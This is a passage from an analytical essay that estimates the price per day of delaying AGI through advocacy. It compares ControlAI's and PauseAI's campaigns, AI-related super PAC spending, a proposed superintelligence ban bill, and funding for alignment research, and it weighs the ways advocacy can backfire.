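| Campaign costs $10 million | 1.8 days | $5.5 million |
| Campaign costs $1 billion | 1.8 days | $550 million |
| Probability rises by 1 point | 18 days | $5.5 million |
| Probability rises by 0.01 points | 4.4 hours | $550 million |
| Slowdown lasts 50 years | 18 days | $5.5 million |
| Slowdown lasts six months | 4.4 hours | $550 million |
| All three ten times better | 6 months | $55,000 |
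| All three ten times worse | 26 minutes | $55 billion |

The prices in the last two rows differ by a factor of a million. At $55 million, a day of delay costs about a ninth of what the forum estimates it is worth. If that price is ten times too low, or the estimated value ten times too high, the day costs slightly more than it is worth.

Donors know the cost of a campaign fairly well. The length of the delay is harder to estimate because the estimate has to allow for overhang and for developers outside the rules. If catch-up progress cancels 44 percent of the five years, for example, the price rises to $98 million per day of delay. The campaign's effect on the law's chance of passing is the hardest to estimate, since a law passes or fails only once and nobody can see what would have happened without the campaign.

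### One campaign's own odds

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence, estimates its own chance of achieving a ban at about 10 percent with $50 million a year and about 30 percent with around $500 million a year (Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*).

Suppose the campaign takes three years and the ban then lasts 7.2 years on average, like a ten-year deal with an even chance of collapsing before it ends. The smaller budget would buy 0.72 expected years of delay for $150 million, or about $570,000 a day ($210 million a year). That is a few times the $20–100 million guessed earlier for bringing genetic enhancement forward by a year. The larger budget would cost another $1.35 billion and add 1.44 expected years, at $2.6 million a day, which is four and a half times the price even by ControlAI's own odds.

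Miotti and his colleagues say that the odds come mostly from gut feeling, though they list six barriers to success. ControlAI must keep a good internal culture as it grows, its estimates of things like advertising reach must be accurate, and it must keep raising money. The issue must become one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must then act on the right understanding of the danger, and the resulting ban must bind or deter every major power. If these six steps were independent and equally likely, each would need a 68 percent chance for the overall chance to reach 10 percent. With a 50 percent chance at each step, the overall chance would be 1.6 percent.

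A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, another version of the proposal, thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and asked for a forecasting record to support them. If $150 million raised the probability by 0.1 percentage points instead of 10, the price would be $57 million a day, almost the same as in the example. The price should also be based on how much ControlAI raises the chance of a ban, which is less than the total chance because other groups or an alarming accident might bring one about anyway. If the chance would be 9 percent without ControlAI, the price is ten times what its odds imply.

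### What small campaigns have achieved

ControlAI has produced measurable results at an earlier stage. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026) counts 125 British lawmakers who signed its statement within 16 months, 93 in Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures. About three staff members recruited them, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Almost half of the previously uncommitted politicians they met later signed. The paper's authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest.

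They compared the campaign with eight others in Britain. The table uses their figures for three of these to work out yearly rates.

| Campaign | Supporting lawmakers | Time | Per year | Per year and parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
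| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for its size, though Zero Hour may have done as well per staff member. The Big Ask needed far more staff and only asked supporters to add their names to a parliamentary motion, but it ended with the world's first binding national climate law. ControlAI's statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much less than a ban. Its supporters have held two debates in the House of Lords and proposed powers to shut down data centres in an emergency, but the campaign has not yet delayed AGI.

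Meetings seem to work better than mass emails. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 messages, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. The roughly 160 meetings account for most of the other signatures. ControlAI has begun to use the same method abroad. ControlAI (2026) credits its work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where it had a single staff member. In the United States, one or two people briefed 18 members of Congress and the offices of more than 90.

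PauseAI, which organises protests and local groups in more than 15 countries, had spent under $600,000 in the three years to 2026. Its largest protest drew 300 people. If that spending raised the chance of a five-year slowdown by one in 100,000, each expected day of delay cost $33 million, less than in the example. Nobody could detect such a small effect, so almost any optimistic guess can make a very cheap organisation look worthwhile. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament agreed with its position but asked for more public support before acting. PauseAI sees building that support as its job.

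A famous open letter can cost even less. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published one asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter brought the idea of a pause into mainstream discussion, but the leading labs did not pause.

### Money on the other side

ControlAI argues that its campaign can be cheap because almost nobody wants to risk extinction. It contrasts the campaign with American fights over abortion and marijuana, which cost roughly $400 million and $185 million in 2024. But AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose from a slowdown, and they have already spent heavily to oppose much milder rules.

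In Britain, lgonza found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters during ControlAI's 16 months of recruiting, while ControlAI met ministers about once. The comparison is a little unfair because ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, but ministers would have to negotiate any treaty.

In the United States, much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Leading the Future is the largest on the industry's side, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It had $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Its rival Public First, which supports stricter regulation, had raised $80 million, half of it from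 Anthropic. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won in November. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 won. These win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of the group's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

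The contest over Alex Bores is a better test of what money can achieve. Bores, a well-known advocate of AI safety who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent $15 million to support him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost despite the nearly two-to-one advantage. But Leading the Future had failures too. It spent $27.38 million on primaries, where it expected its money to matter most, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Graham, a Republican senator, lost in South Carolina, a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

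A donor who wants delay can't count all of Public First's money as support for it. The group wants more oversight, and its biggest funder is building frontier AI. Its ten winning candidates make up only about 2 percent of the House. They may have more influence than their votes alone give them if they write good bills and persuade colleagues, but nobody has estimated how much their election raises the chance of a slowdown.

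If a ban looked likely to pass, the industry would probably spend far more than it did in 2026. ControlAI's early success in Britain came before its opponents had much reason to fight back, so extrapolating from it would be too optimistic.

### Voters and bills

Public opinion favours caution about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In NBC's exit poll on election day in 2026, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

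Supporters of a pause can't assume that these voters share their reasons. Many worry about jobs, hacking or electricity bills. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Texas and Ohio who won partly by appealing to unease about data centres. A politician could satisfy those voters by keeping data centres away from their towns, which would hardly delay AGI.

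Opponents of AI regulation have suffered one clear defeat in Congress. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to override state AI laws through a budget bill, but lawmakers of both parties resisted and Congress removed the provision (Common Dreams, *'What Oligarchy Looks Like'*, 2026). PauseAI US, a separate organisation from PauseAI, says its supporters made 500 calls to their representatives to oppose it. The calls may have helped, but many larger groups opposed the provision too. President Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to sue states over AI laws that it considers too burdensome.

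Advocates have found it much harder to pass a federal law of their own. The most ambitious attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Anyone who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won a majority in the House, but Trump, who opposes a slowdown, can veto bills until January 2029.

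Suppose $100 million would raise this bill's chance of becoming law by 0.1 percentage points. If only American companies stopped, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so the price would be around $550 million per expected day of delay. If the law led to an international agreement that delayed AGI by five years, the price would be around $55 million per expected day. The bill directs the government to pursue such agreements, and most of its value for delaying AGI depends on whether other countries join.

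### Advocacy or alignment research?

In a 2025 report for Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens argues that donors do better to fund advocacy than alignment research, mainly because so few people fund advocacy. AI companies fund a good deal of safety research themselves, while their political spending mostly opposes regulation. Even within policy work, one count found about three times as many researchers as advocates, and quick estimates suggest that putting safety ideas into practice gets less than a tenth as much funding as research. Dickens also thinks research does the most good over 15 years or more, which may be too late.

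Dickens says he had no background in policy and spent only three months on the report. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025), he calls the campaign for a pause the "least-bad plan" and doesn't expect it to succeed. He puts the risk at around 50 percent and thinks every other plan is worse than people believe. He gave the most to PauseAI US the year before and still rates it highly, along with ControlAI and MIRI.

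Another way to compare the two is to treat alignment as a problem with an unknown price. One donor guessed in 2024 that solving it would take about $100 billion and that the field would spend about $1 billion. A donation to research changes the outcome only if it raises total spending above the true cost. That would be almost impossible if both guesses were accurate, but the ratio between them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If a factor of ten is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, research has a 2.3 percent chance of succeeding, and another $10 million raises that chance by about 0.02 percentage points.

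At the rate in the example, $10 million of advocacy adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a five-year slowdown. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, five more years of it would remove about 41 percent. The donation therefore reduces the risk by about 0.004 percent in expectation, and the same amount spent on research would be nearly six times as effective. At ControlAI's odds, the donation adds 0.67 percentage points to the chance of a slowdown, which makes advocacy about 12 times as effective as research.

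With the donor's inputs, his model rated policy work about three times as effective as alignment research. More pessimistic guesses about alignment raised the ratio above 1,000, while a roughly even chance of solving alignment without the government made research the better choice. He had chosen policy work before he built the model and admitted that he would have changed the model if it had favored research. The model is useful mainly for showing which beliefs matter. Funding research is usually better for people who think researchers have a fair chance of solving alignment in time, but for those who think the chance is tiny, even modest odds of political success are enough to favor advocacy.

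Leading figures in AI safety also seem to want more advocacy. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk answered a survey about which sub-fields should get significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Critics pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had given them essays on the same priorities to read. The question was also about additional resources, so respondents could choose advocacy and still think research matters more overall.

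### Can the money find good projects?

The people at the summit broadly agreed that a shortage of talent was holding the field back more than a shortage of funding. This makes the price of advocacy hard to extrapolate, because even if a small team got a result cheaply, a hundred times the money wouldn't necessarily produce a hundred times the result.

ControlAI's plans show where the limits of advocacy spending might be. With $50 million a year, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough to reach all 535 members within three to six months. After that, more staff could only repeat the message or reach less important officials. One reader of the proposal asked how many meetings a third, fourth or fifth employee in Washington would get. Advertising can absorb more money, but ControlAI expects 30 times the spending to bring only 10 to 15 times the views, so each view would cost two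 to three times as much.

At the small end of the scale, money may be scarcer than projects worth funding. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, by a donor who supports both delay and ambitious alignment research, says that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while large sums go to prestigious ones. Most of the donor's grants are under $50,000. A reader replied that when other funders have passed over a project, they may have seen a danger the donor has missed. Both can be right, in which case the field needs people who can tell good small projects from harmful ones more than it needs another large donation.

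### How advocacy can backfire

The most serious objection is that warnings about powerful AI can make people want to build it. One critic of ControlAI's plan argues that this has already happened, because concern about AI risk led to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments may also race to build AI if they become convinced it could be a superweapon. Another reader said that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting atomic weapons, and somebody answered that it had also worked very well for creating them.

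ControlAI replied that company founders are a poor guide to how governments will behave. It argued that an entrepreneur who hears about a powerful technology starts a company, whereas decisions in a democracy involve many people, who should favour caution once they understand the risk of extinction. Dickens agrees that past advocacy has backfired, but he thinks the mistake was to stress how important AI would be instead of how dangerous. Officials in a national security briefing may not make that distinction, because they tend to treat a dangerous technology as an important one.

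Even a small chance of starting a race can cancel the benefit of advocacy. Suppose the $100 million campaign adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a five-year slowdown but also has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a race that brings AGI forward by a year. The expected gain and loss are both 0.005 years, so the net expected delay is zero.

Campaigners can also lose credibility. Eevee's *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (2024) drew one critic who thought that protests made AI safety look childish, and another who thought that warnings of imminent extinction would badly damage the movement's reputation if AGI took longer to arrive. A supporter of a pause was happy to accept that damage, since people would still be alive. But lost credibility can also make later campaigns less likely to succeed. Suppose a campaign now has a 0.1 percent chance of securing a slowdown, and a campaign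 closer to AGI would have a 0.3 percent chance. If a failed early campaign halves the later one's chance, trying twice gives about a 0.25 percent chance, so waiting would be better. There is much less reason to wait if AGI may be only a year or two away.

The evidence on protests is more encouraging than critics expect. Dickens reviewed studies of nationwide protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support, while some evidence suggests that violent ones reduce it. He found no good evidence on small protests, the only kind the pause movement has held so far. One critic in the 2024 discussion accused protesters of calling AI executives evil. When others asked for evidence, he found a video in which protesters called the executives reckless, and conceded he might have misremembered.

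A successful campaign may also produce the wrong law. Some critics fear that pause groups will form alliances with artists, copyright lobbyists and environmentalists, and end up with rules on image generators that do nothing about extinction risk. ControlAI avoids this by campaigning only on superintelligence, but its supporters still have little control over what legislators write. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A ban with that definition would also cover AGI, and regulators might have to argue about whether it covers models already in use. Dickens worries less about imperfect laws because legislators can amend them. In his brief look at historical examples, weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not.

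### Asking staff to leave

Persuading the people who build AI to stop would cost donors almost nothing. On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an appeal to safety-minded staff. If enough skilled people left and didn't join a competitor, development would slow. Nobody knows how many have followed his advice, or how many would have left anyway.

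If employees left AI companies, the delay to AGI would probably be short. The companies can hire replacements, and AI already does much of the work. Even if one company lost so many people that it stopped completely, the delay would be no longer than its lead over its competitors.

The appeal may also persuade safety staff to leave, which could increase the risk. Suppose AGI is two years away, launching it today would carry a 10 percent risk, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If the departures delay AGI by a month and safety work continues as before, the risk at launch falls by 0.07 percentage points. That gain disappears if losing safety staff lowers the yearly reduction from 10 to 9.6 percent. If the yearly reduction drops to 8 percent, the risk at launch is 0.3 percentage points higher than if everyone had stayed. Safety staff who leave can continue their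 research elsewhere, but usually without access to the most advanced models.

Staff who stay can also speak with the authority of insiders. A safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind publicly supported the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act while still in their jobs. But public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. A few well-publicised resignations might therefore do more to slow AI development through politics than through the company's lost work.
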